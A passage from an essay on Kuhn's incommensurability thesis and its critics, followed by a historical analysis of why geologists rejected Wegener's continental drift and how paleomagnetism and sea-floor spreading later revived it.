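The no-overlap principle is too strong if it applies to every kind term. A flea is both an insect and a parasite, and neither group contains the other, yet biologists use both words without trouble. The principle is more convincing when two kinds carry conflicting expectations, as the two kinds of planet do. In that case, an astronomer can't use both terms to describe the sky because nobody can consistently believe both theories. Someone who only wants to compare the theories can define both words and keep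 them apart, as the table above does. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, allowed historians to do this, provided they use the old terms only to talk about old beliefs.

### Is an untranslatable theory a contradiction?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974) doubted that anyone could recognise a truly alien set of concepts. He began by assuming that people share a conceptual scheme if they can translate each other's languages. A radically different scheme would therefore need a language that we cannot translate.

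If we met creatures whose noises we could not translate at all, we would have to credit them with beliefs to call those noises a language, because to assert something is to present oneself as believing it. But we cannot credit anyone with detailed beliefs unless we can interpret what they say. It is hard to see what evidence could show that the creatures are speaking without also giving us a start on translating them.

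Davidson rejected the suggestion that the noises are a language if they fit the creatures' experience, whether or not we can translate them. He argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme would then have to be a set of sentences that are largely true but that we cannot translate, and he did not think we understand truth in a foreign language apart from translation. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. An English theory of truth for German has to produce statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", and the second half of that statement translates the German sentence.

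The last step is open to doubt. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not translate much of what adult scientists say, but they would be wrong to conclude that adults have no concepts that nine-year-olds lack. Nagel's children can understand some adult speech, which gives them a reason to think that the rest means something too. The example therefore does not challenge Davidson's point about total failure of translation, but it shows that a large partial failure is easy to imagine.

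Davidson also made a simpler objection, that Kuhn was "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution" but did so in the language of people who live after it. Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, developed this objection in 1981. He argued that it is incoherent to call Galileo's concepts incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length, because a historian who can explain a theory in modern English has already translated it.

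These objections are strongest against Kuhn's early remark that scientists in rival paradigms work in different worlds. They are much weaker against the later thesis, because Davidson accepted that one language may have words whose range no expression in another language matches. He thought such failures make sense if they are local, since people can describe them against a background of successful translation. Kuhn wrote almost the same in 1990, arguing that two vocabularies must overlap in major ways, or a speaker of one would have no starting point for learning the other.

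Davidson still denied that a local failure of translation proves a difference of concepts, because the cause might always be a difference of belief. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the smaller mast, or he may use "yawl" differently. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. Davidson thought interpreters always proceed like this, choosing the reading that makes speakers mostly right, and that no general principle settles where a difference of belief ends and a difference of concepts begins.

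When Copernicus said that the planets go round the sun, either he believed that the sun goes round itself or he used "planet" for a different set of bodies than earlier astronomers did. The rest of his book rules out the first reading, so in this case Davidson's method supports Kuhn's claim that the meaning changed.

### Learning a language without translating it

Critics charged that historians refute Kuhn by explaining old theories. Kuhn replied by distinguishing translation from interpretation, as McDowell (2025) explains in *Thomas Kuhn and the Causal Theory of Reference*. In Kuhn's strict sense, to translate is to replace the words of a text with words that already exist in another language, without changing what those words mean. Historians who make sense of an old text are doing what he called interpretation, which means learning a new language or an older version of their own.

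Max Planck's early papers on radiation are one of Kuhn's examples. Modern readers take Planck's "energy element" to be an indivisible quantum of energy. Kuhn argued that before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range of energies, all of them physically possible. A historian who explains this teaches readers a new use of the phrase, and they can then read Planck's papers with that use in mind.

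Putnam could reply that the historian did the teaching in English. The disagreement is partly about the word "translate". Putnam is right that historians translate old theories if translating can include adding newly explained terms to English, but Kuhn is right that they often cannot if it means only replacing the old terms with existing English ones. Both agree that a modern reader can come to understand Planck. Kuhn wrote that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another.

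Learning a theory's terms takes considerable effort, as Kuhn showed with the word "force" in Newton's physics. A student first needs words for bodies, places, times and accelerations, which do not depend on Newton's theory. The teacher then uses almost no definitions and instead shows the student examples of forces, such as muscular effort, a stretched spring and certain kinds of motion. The motions are the hard part because children and followers of Aristotle think a thrown stone moves under force, while a falling stone or a spinning top moves without any. Newtonians hold that forces act in all of these cases, and that only a body moving in a straight line at constant speed is free of them. Kuhn still remembered the lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to help him lose his earlier intuitions.

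Students also have to learn "force", "mass" and "weight" together, partly from the laws that connect them. Kuhn imagined two groups who do this in opposite orders. The first learns what mass is from Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and then discovers the law of gravity by observation. The second learns what mass is from the law of gravity and then discovers the second law. The groups agree about every fact until astronomers find that the moon's orbit does not match the theory. Each group is then willing to change the law it discovered, because it treats the law it learned first as part of what "mass" means. Kuhn offered no evidence that real physicists divide in this way, and he noted that most of them learn by a mixture of routes.

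Kuhn calls anyone who has learned both vocabularies bilingual. Such a person must always remember which one they are using, because the same sentence can make a different statement in each, and strong evidence for one statement may not be evidence for the other.

### Different meanings, same things

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler argued that theories can be compared without translation. According to Sankey, Scheffler thought that both critics and defenders of incommensurability had confused a word's sense (how it describes something) with its reference (what it applies to). "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses but both refer to Venus. Two claims can conflict if they refer to the same thing, even if the people who make them think of it very differently.

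Scheffler's argument works well for the word "earth". Ptolemy and Copernicus had different concepts of the earth, but both meant the body we stand on, so Ptolemy's claim that it was at rest contradicted Copernicus's claim that it moved. The argument works less well for "planet", because the word's reference changed along with its sense.

From the 1970s, philosophers tried to strengthen Scheffler's answer with the causal theory of reference, which Putnam and Saul Kripke developed. On this theory, a word gets its reference when somebody applies it to a sample, and later speakers inherit that reference, however much their beliefs change. "Gold" would then refer to whatever is the same kind of stuff as the original samples. Chemists now know that this stuff is the element with atomic number 79, but it was that element before they knew.

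McDowell shows that Kuhn admired this theory, although most readers suppose it refutes him. Kuhn thought it explained very well how people could keep referring to the sun, the moon and Mars through the Copernican revolution, but he denied that it could do the same for the kind "planet". He also thought it came close to working for gold.

Putnam's main example was water. He claimed that the word already referred to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew water's composition. Kuhn objected that H₂O includes ice and steam. Chemists in 1750 classified solids, liquids and gases as different kinds of substance and regarded being liquid as essential to water. To pick out what they called water, a modern chemist needs two properties, being H₂O and being liquid. But if two properties are needed, there could be three or four, and philosophers must again ask which properties determine what a word refers to,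 the question that the causal theory was meant to avoid.

Sankey agrees that the simple causal theory fails. Any sample belongs to many kinds, so the person who introduces a word needs a description to specify which kind they mean. Later versions combine a causal link with a description, which allows reference to change, though Sankey thinks they leave little room for radical change.

Two theories can be compared in many respects if their terms refer to some of the same things. A chemist in 1750 and a chemist today would agree that a lake contains water, so they can disagree about what that water is made of. Ptolemy and Copernicus had five planets in common, so astronomers can ask what each of the five orbits. Kuhn's example shows that the causal theory cannot guarantee that a term's reference stays constant, but the reference of "water" did not shift far enough to stop chemists from comparing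 the old and new theories.

Phlogiston is a harder case because no such substance exists. Joseph Priestley called a gas "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it was ordinary air without its phlogiston. If "phlogiston" refers to nothing, then "dephlogisticated air" seems to refer to nothing either, and Priestley's reports about it seem not to be about anything. But he had made the gas by heating a red compound of mercury and found that candles burned vigorously in it.

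In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that a term's reference can vary from one use to the next. When Priestley reported how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas he had just inhaled, which was oxygen, so his report could be true. When he used the same term to mean whatever remains after phlogiston has left the air, he referred to nothing. On Kitcher's account, a historian can replace the term with "oxygen" wherever Priestley was referring to that gas, and say which of his claims were correct.

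In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1982), Kuhn replied that Kitcher had treated the preservation of reference as the only test of a translation. A translation that preserves only reference can lose the reasoning behind a theory. Priestley, for example, thought that a flame goes out when the air around it can hold no more phlogiston, so air without any should support a flame best. Anyone who reads "oxygen" in place of "dephlogisticated air" can no longer follow this argument. Kitcher's method is enough for finding out which of Priestley's observations were right, but not for understanding why the theory seemed reasonable or what its supporters would have predicted next.

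### A crucial experiment without a common language

In passages that McDowell quotes, Kuhn argued late in his life that if scientists cannot state two beliefs in the same language, they cannot compare both directly with the same observations. He added that the reasons why one belief survives still rest mainly on observation. The first claim is too strong for many predictions. An astronomer can work out where Mars will be tonight from Ptolemy's system and from Copernicus's, then check both predictions against the sky. This requires a common way of giving positions in the sky, but not a common word for planets.

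Feyerabend had made an even stronger claim in 1962, that the meaning of an observation report depends on the theory scientists use to interpret it. On this view, "the ball fell down" means one thing to an Aristotelian, who thinks the ball is heading for its natural place, and another to a Newtonian, who thinks gravity is pulling it. A prediction from one theory therefore never formally contradicts a prediction from the other. Sankey reports an objection from the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who wondered in what sense such theories could be rivals.

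Feyerabend thought that scientists can test such theories against each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his model of how they do it. His example was the dispute between two theories of heat around 1900. In the older theory, classical thermodynamics, physicists treated temperature and entropy (roughly, how far energy has become unavailable for work) as properties of matter in bulk, without assuming anything about what matter consists of. They took it as a strict law that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. In the newer kinetic theory, heat is the motion of molecules, temperature measures their average energy, and a decrease in entropy is extremely unlikely but possible. Feyerabend therefore held that the two sides meant different things by "temperature" and "entropy".

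Naturalists had known since the 1820s that tiny grains suspended in a liquid jiggle constantly, which is called Brownian motion. Few physicists saw it as a threat to classical thermodynamics. In 1905 Albert Einstein used the kinetic theory to predict how far the grains should wander as molecules strike them from all sides. If *x* is the distance a grain moves along a line in time *t*, the average value of *x*² is 2*Dt*, where *D* depends on the temperature, the liquid's viscosity and the size of the grain. The typical distance therefore only doubles when the time quadruples. Jean Perrin then measured the movements of grains under a microscope and confirmed the prediction.

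In Feyerabend's model, the new theory wins because scientists use it to predict something that the old theory cannot explain, and the two theories' predictions need not formally contradict each other. He also argued that physicists who had only the old theory could never have found out that Brownian motion refutes it. To show this directly, they would have had to measure the heat that a single grain takes from the liquid and the work it does, which he thought no instrument could do. He concluded that scientists should welcome theories incommensurable with established ones, since they may need them to discover what is wrong with the established ones.

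The case is good evidence that a test can succeed even when terms change meaning between theories. The test convinced a prominent opponent, the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had argued for years that science could do without atoms and who accepted them by 1909. The case is weaker evidence for Feyerabend's view that scientists have no neutral language for their observations, because Perrin measured distances and times, which both sides understood in the same way whichever theory of heat they held.

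The model also depends on the new theory yielding a distinctive prediction that people can check. Copernicus's theory had none to offer in 1543.

### What a judge has to learn

Kuhn came to think that people evaluate a scientific statement in two steps, though they seldom separate them. They first determine whether the statement is a candidate for being true or false, which depends on the vocabulary they use. Then they weigh the evidence by the normal rules. A judge who skips the first step may weigh evidence about a different statement from the one that was made. A follower of Aristotle who hears that a moving body needs no force to keep it going may think of a cart, which stops when the horse stops pulling, and conclude that the claim is false. A Newtonian counts friction as a force that stops the cart, so the cart is no counterexample.

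Judges can often test a theory's predictions without learning its vocabulary, since they need only the terms used to report the results. Without that vocabulary, it is harder to judge the theory's simplicity and scope, which scientists weigh along with accuracy. In Ptolemy's vocabulary, Copernicus's law that the planets orbit the sun applies to five of the seven planets and the earth, which looks like an arbitrary collection. In Copernicus's vocabulary, it is a single generalisation that also applies to undiscovered planets. A judge who relies on a translation is therefore likely to underrate a new theory's simplicity and scope, even if the translation identifies every individual body correctly.

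Learning the vocabulary takes time, and a critic usually has to learn it from people who already use it. In Kuhn's account, students learn a term from someone who can show them which situations it applies to, and they learn some of the theory's laws in the process. To understand Newton's "mass", a critic has to work with Newton's laws for a while but does not have to believe them.

Kuhn also argued in 1990 that a community could not evaluate a new theory that required it to change how it classified things unless the old and new vocabularies overlapped greatly. This is plausible for the revolutions he studied, in which astronomers and chemists on both sides shared most of their language and many of their instruments. If the overlap were much smaller, a judge could still check any predictions stated in familiar terms, but would have little basis for assessing the explanations behind them.

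## Why was continental drift rejected?

Geologists in the 1920s understood the claim that continents move, but most of them rejected it. Continental drift is therefore a better test of Kuhn's ideas about standards than of his ideas about translation. It is also an awkward case for anyone who trusts the collective judgement of specialists, because the claim was right. Geologists accepted it only in the 1960s, with the help of magnetic evidence that nobody had in the 1920s.

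### Wegener's theory and its rivals

Alfred Wegener (1880–1930) was a German meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy. In 1910 he noticed in a new atlas that the submerged edges of Africa and South America have similar shapes. A year later he came across fossil evidence that land had once connected the two continents. He had been reading geology seriously for only about four months when he presented his theory to a meeting of geologists in Frankfurt in January 1912. He expanded it into a book, *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, in 1915. Most English-speaking geologists came to know the theory through the 1924 translation of the third edition.

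Wegener (1922) argued against three older accounts. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess had compared the earth to a drying apple. He thought that as the planet cooled and shrank, its crust wrinkled into mountains and parts of it collapsed to form ocean basins, so land and sea floor could change places. Most geologists in North America followed James Dwight Dana, who also believed the earth was shrinking but thought the continents and oceans had formed early and stayed in place. Others explained why the same fossils appear on opposite sides of an ocean by proposing that land bridges had once crossed it and later sunk.

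In *Continental Drift*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes gives three reasons why the contraction theory was already failing. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found hundreds of miles of folded and overlapping rock, far more than a cooling planet could plausibly produce. Gravity measurements showed that mountains float on a denser layer, a principle called isostasy. Physicists also discovered that radioactive elements heat the earth from inside, so it might not be cooling steadily.

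Isostasy was central to Wegener's argument. Fossils suggested that land had once joined the continents, but continental rock is too light for that land to have sunk into the ocean floor. Wegener concluded that the continents had formed a single mass, which he called Pangaea, and had then moved apart.

He supported this with geological and fossil evidence. The Cape Mountains of South Africa appear to continue in South America, south of Buenos Aires, and the ancient rocks of Brazil match those of the West African coast. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print run across the tear. *Glossopteris*, a fern that grew in the Permian period more than 250 million years ago, left identical fossils on all the southern continents. A land bridge long enough to join them would have crossed several climate zones, so Wegener thought the plants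 at its two ends should have differed.

Wegener's strongest argument came from ancient climates. Some 300 million years ago, glaciers left deposits in South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. If these lands had always been where they are now, ice would have had to cover most of the southern hemisphere and reach into the tropics. On Wegener's map, the glaciated areas come together around a south pole near southern Africa and cover no more ground than the ice sheets of the recent ice ages.

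### What Wegener got wrong

Wegener put the opening of the North Atlantic far too late. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, a chapter of *A Brief History of Geology*, traces this to Wegener's reading of a published survey of twenty palaeontologists' views on when the old land connections disappeared. Most of the data pointed to a separation of Europe and North America in the Jurassic, more than 145 million years ago, but Wegener thought they allowed a separation within the last few million years. He even matched up ridges of debris that ice-age glaciers had left on the two sides of the Atlantic. O'Hara thinks these mistakes played a large part in the criticism Wegener received.

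A late separation also implies fast movement. A gap of 1,500 kilometres needs a speed of 1.5 metres a year if it opened over the last million years, but only 2.5 centimetres a year if it took 60 million. Wegener believed that astronomers had already measured such fast movement in Greenland. According to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, he calculated that Greenland and Scandinavia were separating by 11 metres a year, though he admitted that the measurements were not accurate. The real figure is about 2.5 centimetres, so his estimate was more than 400 times too high. Satellite receivers at 58 stations now show Greenland moving north-west by about 2 centimetres a year, according to AlphaGalileo's *Greenland is shrinking slightly and drifting slowly towards northwest*.

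The early observers found their longitude by comparing the stars with a clock. Because the earth rotates, each second of clock error put Sabine Island, off the east coast of Greenland, about 120 metres out of place. For a while this error looked like confirmation of continental drift. In 1934 *Wegener Theory*, a newspaper article in Papers Past, reported new measurements by a surveyor named Jelstrup, who used wireless time signals. He found that the island had apparently shifted 615 metres west since 1870, about ten metres a year, and put the error in the older observations at 83 metres or more.

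Danish surveyors then used first-class instruments to measure the position of a pillar on Greenland's west coast in 1927 and 1936, and got practically the same result both times. At Wegener's speed of ten metres a year, the pillar should have moved 90 metres. The result was strong evidence against that speed, but no evidence against drift at the real speed, which would have moved the pillar less than 20 centimetres.

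### The missing mechanism

The usual explanation of the rejection is that Wegener could not say what moved the continents. He was himself tentative about the cause. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes how he noticed that great mountain ranges tend to lie on the western edges of continents, like the Andes, or on the side facing the equator, like the Himalayas. If a continent crumples at its leading edge, the continents must be moving west and towards the equator, so he looked for forces that act in those directions. He suggested the tidal pull of the sun and moon for the westward movement, and the "pole-fleeing force", a slight push on floating bodies caused by the earth's bulge at the equator, for the movement towards the equator. Krause (2007), in *Die Polfluchtkraft*, confirms that Wegener never reached a clear view of which forces were responsible.

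The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both forces were far too weak to move continents. In the usual textbook version of his argument, a tidal drag strong enough to do so would have stopped the earth's rotation within a few years. He also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to plough through, because a floor soft enough to give way to such tiny forces would have lost its hills and valleys long ago.

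Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener proposed were too weak to move continents. But Oreskes denies that geologists rejected drift for lack of a mechanism, because they discussed several others in the 1920s. They already knew that the layer beneath the crust could flow. Scandinavia is still rising after the ice sheet that weighed it down melted, so material must be moving beneath it. If continents can move up and down, they might also move sideways, given enough force and time.

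Reginald Daly of Harvard proposed that continents slide downhill under their own weight over a glassy layer. The Irish physicist and geologist John Joly proposed that radioactive heat builds up until the layer below the continents melts, and that weak forces can then shift them. In 1929 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in the mantle, the thick layer under the crust. The currents rise at the mid-ocean ridges, carry the continents apart and sink at the ocean trenches. Geologists now accept that convection in the mantle moves the continents.

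Holmes also answered the objection that the mantle was too stiff to flow. Earthquake waves cross the mantle as if it were solid, but they pass in minutes. Pitch shatters under a hammer yet flows over months, and the mantle might likewise be rigid during an earthquake and soft over millions of years. Theories of convection did not persuade Jeffreys, who complained that their supporters did not specify how the material deforms, so nobody could evaluate them.

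The case resembles the reception of Newton's gravity, which also lacked a mechanism. But Newton's predictions were extremely accurate, whereas the main number Wegener offered, the speed of Greenland's drift, was wrong. Wegener's critics also went further than Newton's by claiming that drift was inconsistent with accepted physics. The philosophers Erik Weber and Dunja Šešelja regard this inconsistency as the main reason for the rejection. Pellegrini, who quotes them, objects that they attribute this reason to the geologists of the time without showing that the geologists held it. Some, including Jeffreys, certainly did. But the physics was the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so it cannot explain why Americans were more hostile than Europeans.

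### The standards of American geologists

Oreskes (1999) uses archives from three continents to argue, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, that drift seemed to conflict with the basic standards of practice in American geology. She traces the conflict to American geologists' commitment to weighing several hypotheses at once, their version of isostasy, and their practice of using the present to interpret the past.

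American geologists thought good science was inductive, so they should collect observations first and keep theories modest and close to them. As part of this ideal, they favoured the method of multiple working hypotheses, which the Chicago geologist Thomas Chamberlin had described in 1890. Under this method, a geologist should invent every reasonable explanation of a set of facts and test the explanations against one another, because anyone with a single favourite will start to see only the facts that suit it. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, Chamberlin doubted that a geologist's problem is often "explicable by a single simple cause". Oreskes adds that Americans also associated pluralism in science with democracy.

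Wegener's book broke both rules. He stated his hypothesis in the first chapter and supported it in the rest, and he used one idea to explain mountains, fossils and climates. This looked autocratic to American readers. Edward Berry, an American palaeontologist, complained that Wegener had started with an idea and then searched the literature selectively for evidence to support it.

The British geologist Philip Lake made the same complaint in a 1922 review, writing that Wegener "is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause" (excerpted in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*). Americans did not always follow the method themselves. Rollin Chamberlin, Thomas's son and a fellow geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections to drift in 1926. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* cites the philosopher Ronald Giere,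 who found Rollin much more concerned with defending his father's theory of how the earth formed than with practising his father's method.

The conflict over isostasy was more technical. In the nineteenth century, the British scientists John Henry Pratt and George Airy had explained in different ways how mountains float. Pratt thought that the crust reaches the same depth everywhere and is less dense under mountains. Airy thought that its density is uniform and that mountains have deep roots, like icebergs. If the crust has a density of 2.67 grams per cubic centimetre and, on Pratt's model, a depth of 100 kilometres, then the column of crust under a plateau 5 kilometres high is 105 kilometres tall, including the plateau. It weighs the same as its neighbours if its density is 2.67 × 100/105, or about 2.54. On Airy's model, the plateau has the same density as the rest of the crust, 2.67, and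 a root that extends into the denser rock below. If that rock has a density of 3.27, the root must be 5 × 2.67/(3.27 − 2.67), or about 22 kilometres, deep.

Both models balance the mountains, but the American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie chose Pratt's because it made the calculations easier. They used it to predict the effects of isostasy on gravity across the United States very precisely, and their colleagues came to treat this success as proof that Pratt was right. Drifting continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, which Pratt's model did not allow. Americans rejected drift rather than give up a model that had worked so well. Fano and Macchia point out that the success of Pratt's model did not show that Airy's would fail on the same data.

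Uniformitarianism is the principle that geologists should explain the past by what they can observe today. Charles Schuchert of Yale, the leading American authority on the history of the continents, took it to mean that the earth's details change while its large-scale arrangement stays much the same. Geologists used fossils to work out ancient climates, assuming for example that tropical latitudes had tropical animals. If continents moved, winds and ocean currents would have changed, and this assumption could be wrong. After struggling with the problem for at least fifteen years, Schuchert decided that accepting drift would almost mean giving up his way of doing geology.

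Fano and Macchia reply with Stephen Jay Gould's distinction between the constancy of natural laws and the constancy of the earth's condition. Geology needs only constant laws, and drift does not violate them. The reply is sound, but Gould published the distinction in 1965, decades after geologists first rejected drift.

Oreskes's account explains much, including why critics attacked Wegener's character as a scientist as well as his facts. It only partly supports Kuhn's claim that rivals lack shared standards. Geologists who appealed to Pratt's model or to a stable earth were asking whether drift fit the theories they accepted. Europeans asked the same question but had accepted different theories.

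Americans also applied their standards unevenly when they judged land bridges. In the early 1930s Schuchert and Bailey Willis proposed that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had connected the continents from time to time and then sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain. That is a serious fault by inductive standards, but the idea won wide acceptance and made Wegener's fossil evidence much less persuasive.

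### The New York symposium

Historians often treat a 1926 symposium on drift in New York as the turning point in America. The American Association of Petroleum Geologists held the symposium, and Wegener sent an abstract for someone to read on his behalf (Oreskes 1999, *To Reconcile Historical Geology with Isostasy*). The association published a volume of fifteen papers in 1928.

*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this account. Americans had discussed drift extensively before 1926, and the article argues that the meeting mattered little compared with the volume, which contained "what purported to be papers given at New York". It blames the final rejection on a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion, and says that Willis and Schuchert completed the rejection with coordinated articles in 1932.

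Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, also describes a concerted effort, and emphasises the textbooks from which American students learned that continents do not move. His account should be read with some caution, because he writes in the preface that he looked for cover-ups and "found what I was looking for", which is close to what Lake and Berry had accused Wegener of doing.

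There are good reasons to doubt that the symposium settled the matter. Even in 1926 the Yale geologist Chester Longwell, who later wrote textbooks that opposed drift, saw it as a promising solution to some troublesome puzzles. And if American opinion hardened in 1932, the lack of a mechanism is a weaker explanation for the rejection, because in 1929 Holmes had published a much better mechanism than Wegener's.

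### Europe and the southern hemisphere

European opinion was divided. Wegener's supporters included Holmes, Joly and the Swiss geologist Émile Argand, who argued that the Alps formed when Africa pushed into Europe. A reviewer in *Nature* wrote in 1922 that the theory, if confirmed, might change geology as much as Copernicus had changed astronomy. But the critics Jeffreys and Lake were British, most Belgian and Italian geologists rejected drift, and Norwegians received it coolly. Geo365, a Norwegian geology magazine, reports that Olaf Holtedahl dismissed it in 1919 and that the explorer Fridtjof Nansen was unusual in taking similar ideas seriously.

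Support for continental drift was often strongest among geologists who studied rocks the theory explained. Dutch geologists, many of whom worked in Indonesia, welcomed it as an answer to geological problems they faced there. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit knew the glacial deposits and fossils of the south at first hand. He visited South America in 1923 to check whether its rocks matched those of Africa, as Wegener claimed, and reported in 1927 that they did.

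O'Hara therefore suggests a simpler explanation than Oreskes's. Most of the evidence lay in the southern hemisphere, which few American geologists had seen. Daly, the obvious exception, was the strongest supporter of drift in the United States. Differences in familiarity with the evidence would also explain some of the variation within Europe, which Oreskes's thesis about American standards does not address. The two explanations are compatible, since a geologist who has not seen the rocks has to rely more on general principles.

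Prejudice against Wegener is a less convincing explanation. According to the US Geological Survey's popular history, geologists saw him as a mere meteorologist meddling in their field. In a 1999 book chapter, whose text also appears as *Plate tectonics* (2011), Oreskes counters that scientists respected his work in geophysics and that *Nature* gave him a full-page obituary. By the late 1920s, people associated drift as much with Joly and Holmes as with Wegener.

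### How strong was the evidence?

Perhaps geologists were justified by any standard in rejecting drift. Wegener was wrong about the dates, forces and speed. The fit of the coastlines might have been chance, and some critics complained that it required arbitrary changes to the shapes of the continents.

Fano and Macchia used Bayesian reasoning to try to weigh all the evidence available in the early 1930s. They estimated how probable each piece of evidence would be if continents drift and if they do not.

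| Evidence | Probability if continents drift | Probability if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Ancient climates | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fossils | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Matching rocks | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coastlines | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No direct evidence of movement | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| American gravity data | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Fano and Macchia gave drift a starting probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19, because it was speculative and upset a familiar picture of the earth. Dividing the two probabilities in each row and multiplying the results gives 9 × 9 × 9 × 2.25 × 1/9 × 4/9 = 81. The odds become 81 to 19, so the probability of drift is 0.81, and they conclude that rejecting it was not rational.

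They say that small changes to the numbers make little difference, but a critic could have defended some changes that make a large one. A geologist who believed in land bridges might have given the fossils a probability of 0.5 without drift, which alone lowers the result from 0.81 to 0.46. Jeffreys's evidence that the mantle is stiff has no row of its own. If it were four times as probable without drift as with it, the original result would fall to 0.52, and making both changes gives 0.18. On the other hand, nobody in the 1930s could have measured a movement of 2 centimetres a year, so the absence of direct evidence should perhaps not count against drift. Removing that row raises the original result to 0.97.

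The exercise shows how much the judgment of drift depended on land bridges and the stiffness of the mantle, both of which geologists could investigate. It does not establish that they ought to have believed in drift.

### Believing a theory and working on it

In the 1970s, Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means believing it, from pursuing it, which means thinking it promising enough to work on. Pursuit needs much less evidence than acceptance. Fano and Macchia rely on this distinction themselves, concluding that it was at least rational to pursue drift in the 1930s, if not to accept it fully. Even a geologist who put the probability of drift at 0.18 had reason to want somebody to work on it, because it could explain so much if it were true.

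The alternatives were also weak. In 1921 Daly complained to a colleague about the "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building". Given Wegener's errors and the objections from physics, it was reasonable not to believe him in 1926, but much less reasonable to call his theory unscientific or to treat land bridges as a refutation of it.

Some Americans thought drift was worth testing. Daly persuaded the Carnegie Institution of Washington to pay for du Toit's journey to South America. But du Toit's long synthesis of the evidence, published in 1937, had little effect in North America. The failure was collective, since no individual geologist had a duty to drop other work and study drift, especially one who had never seen the southern rocks. Kuhn thought that science benefits when a few people develop an unpopular theory while the rest carry on as before, and American geology gave those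 few very little encouragement.

Chamberlin's method was to keep several working hypotheses in play, which gave geologists good reason to include drift among them until some fact eliminated it. His followers did not treat drift this way, and in 1944 Willis called it a fairy tale.

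## What changed geologists' minds, and did their standards change?

Continental drift had few believers left when Willis called it a fairy tale. The evidence that revived it came mostly from physicists and oceanographers, who measured the magnetism of rocks and mapped the sea floor. Within about twenty-five years, nearly all geologists accepted that continents move.

### Magnetism in old rocks

Iron minerals in lava take on the direction of the earth's magnetic field as they cool, and often keep it. A compass needle that is free to tilt lies flat at the magnetic equator and points straight down at the magnetic pole. If the field has the shape of a bar magnet's, the tangent of the needle's dip is twice the tangent of the latitude, so lava magnetized at a dip of 49 degrees cooled about 30 degrees from the equator.

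*Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* describes how physicists used this effect in the 1950s, once they had a more sensitive magnetometer. Patrick Blackett's group in London concluded that England had turned 30 degrees clockwise and moved north, and that India had moved 7,000 kilometres north in the last 80 million years, or almost 9 centimetres a year.

Keith Runcorn's group in Newcastle thought at first that the pole had moved while the continents stayed still. They calculated where the north pole must have been when European rocks of each age formed, and joined the points into a curve. If only the pole had moved, every continent's rocks should give the same curve. North American rocks gave a curve consistently displaced from the European one, and the displacement disappeared when the two continents were assumed to have once been joined. Runcorn then became a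 supporter of drift.

Few geologists followed him. Most were unfamiliar with the method, and it had weaknesses. In *The Zebra Pattern*, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley recalls spending the summer of 1951 sawing about 300 cubes of rock, then finding that banging a sample on a table could turn its magnetism by as much as 90 degrees. Researchers soon learned to remove the unstable part of the magnetism, but the method still gave latitude but not longitude, and it relied on untested assumptions about the ancient magnetic field. Dan McKenzie, one of the founders of plate tectonics, later wrote that long and complicated chains of reasoning are rarely correct in the earth sciences.

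### A young ocean floor

Meanwhile, researchers using echo sounders had found that the mid-ocean ridges form a single system about 60,000 kilometres long, with frequent earthquakes and a strong flow of heat. In a paper he circulated in 1960 and published in 1962, the Princeton geologist Harry Hess explained this by proposing that molten rock rises at the ridges and becomes new sea floor, which moves away on both sides and eventually sinks back into the earth. In his account, the continents are carried along, so they do not have to plough through the ocean floor as Wegener had supposed.

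A key fact for Hess was that sea-floor sediment is thin. At present rates it would have built up in about 260 million years, only 6 per cent of the earth's age. Ruse (1981), in *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?*, notes that an expanding earth would also have explained this, because the sediment would have been spread over a growing area. Hess refused this "easy way out" because nobody knew what could make the earth expand, and he complained that the older versions of drift also lacked a known cause. He called his paper "an essay in geopoetry", but he still wanted causes of a kind that geologists knew.

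### Morley's two rejections

In 1961 Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff published a map of the magnetic field over the north-eastern Pacific. It showed long parallel stripes, alternately stronger and weaker than average, some of them more than 1,000 kilometres long. Mason and Raff said they could not explain them. The stripes did not match the hills and valleys of the sea floor, and gravity surveys found no sign of buried sheets of denser rock.

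Morley had spent years on magnetic surveys of Canada and had never seen such a regular pattern. In December 1962 he read a paper by Robert Dietz, who had published much the same idea as Hess, and saw an explanation for it. If the earth's field reverses from time to time, new sea floor will be magnetised in one direction for a while and then in the other. Rock magnetised in today's direction strengthens the field above it, and oppositely magnetised rock weakens it.

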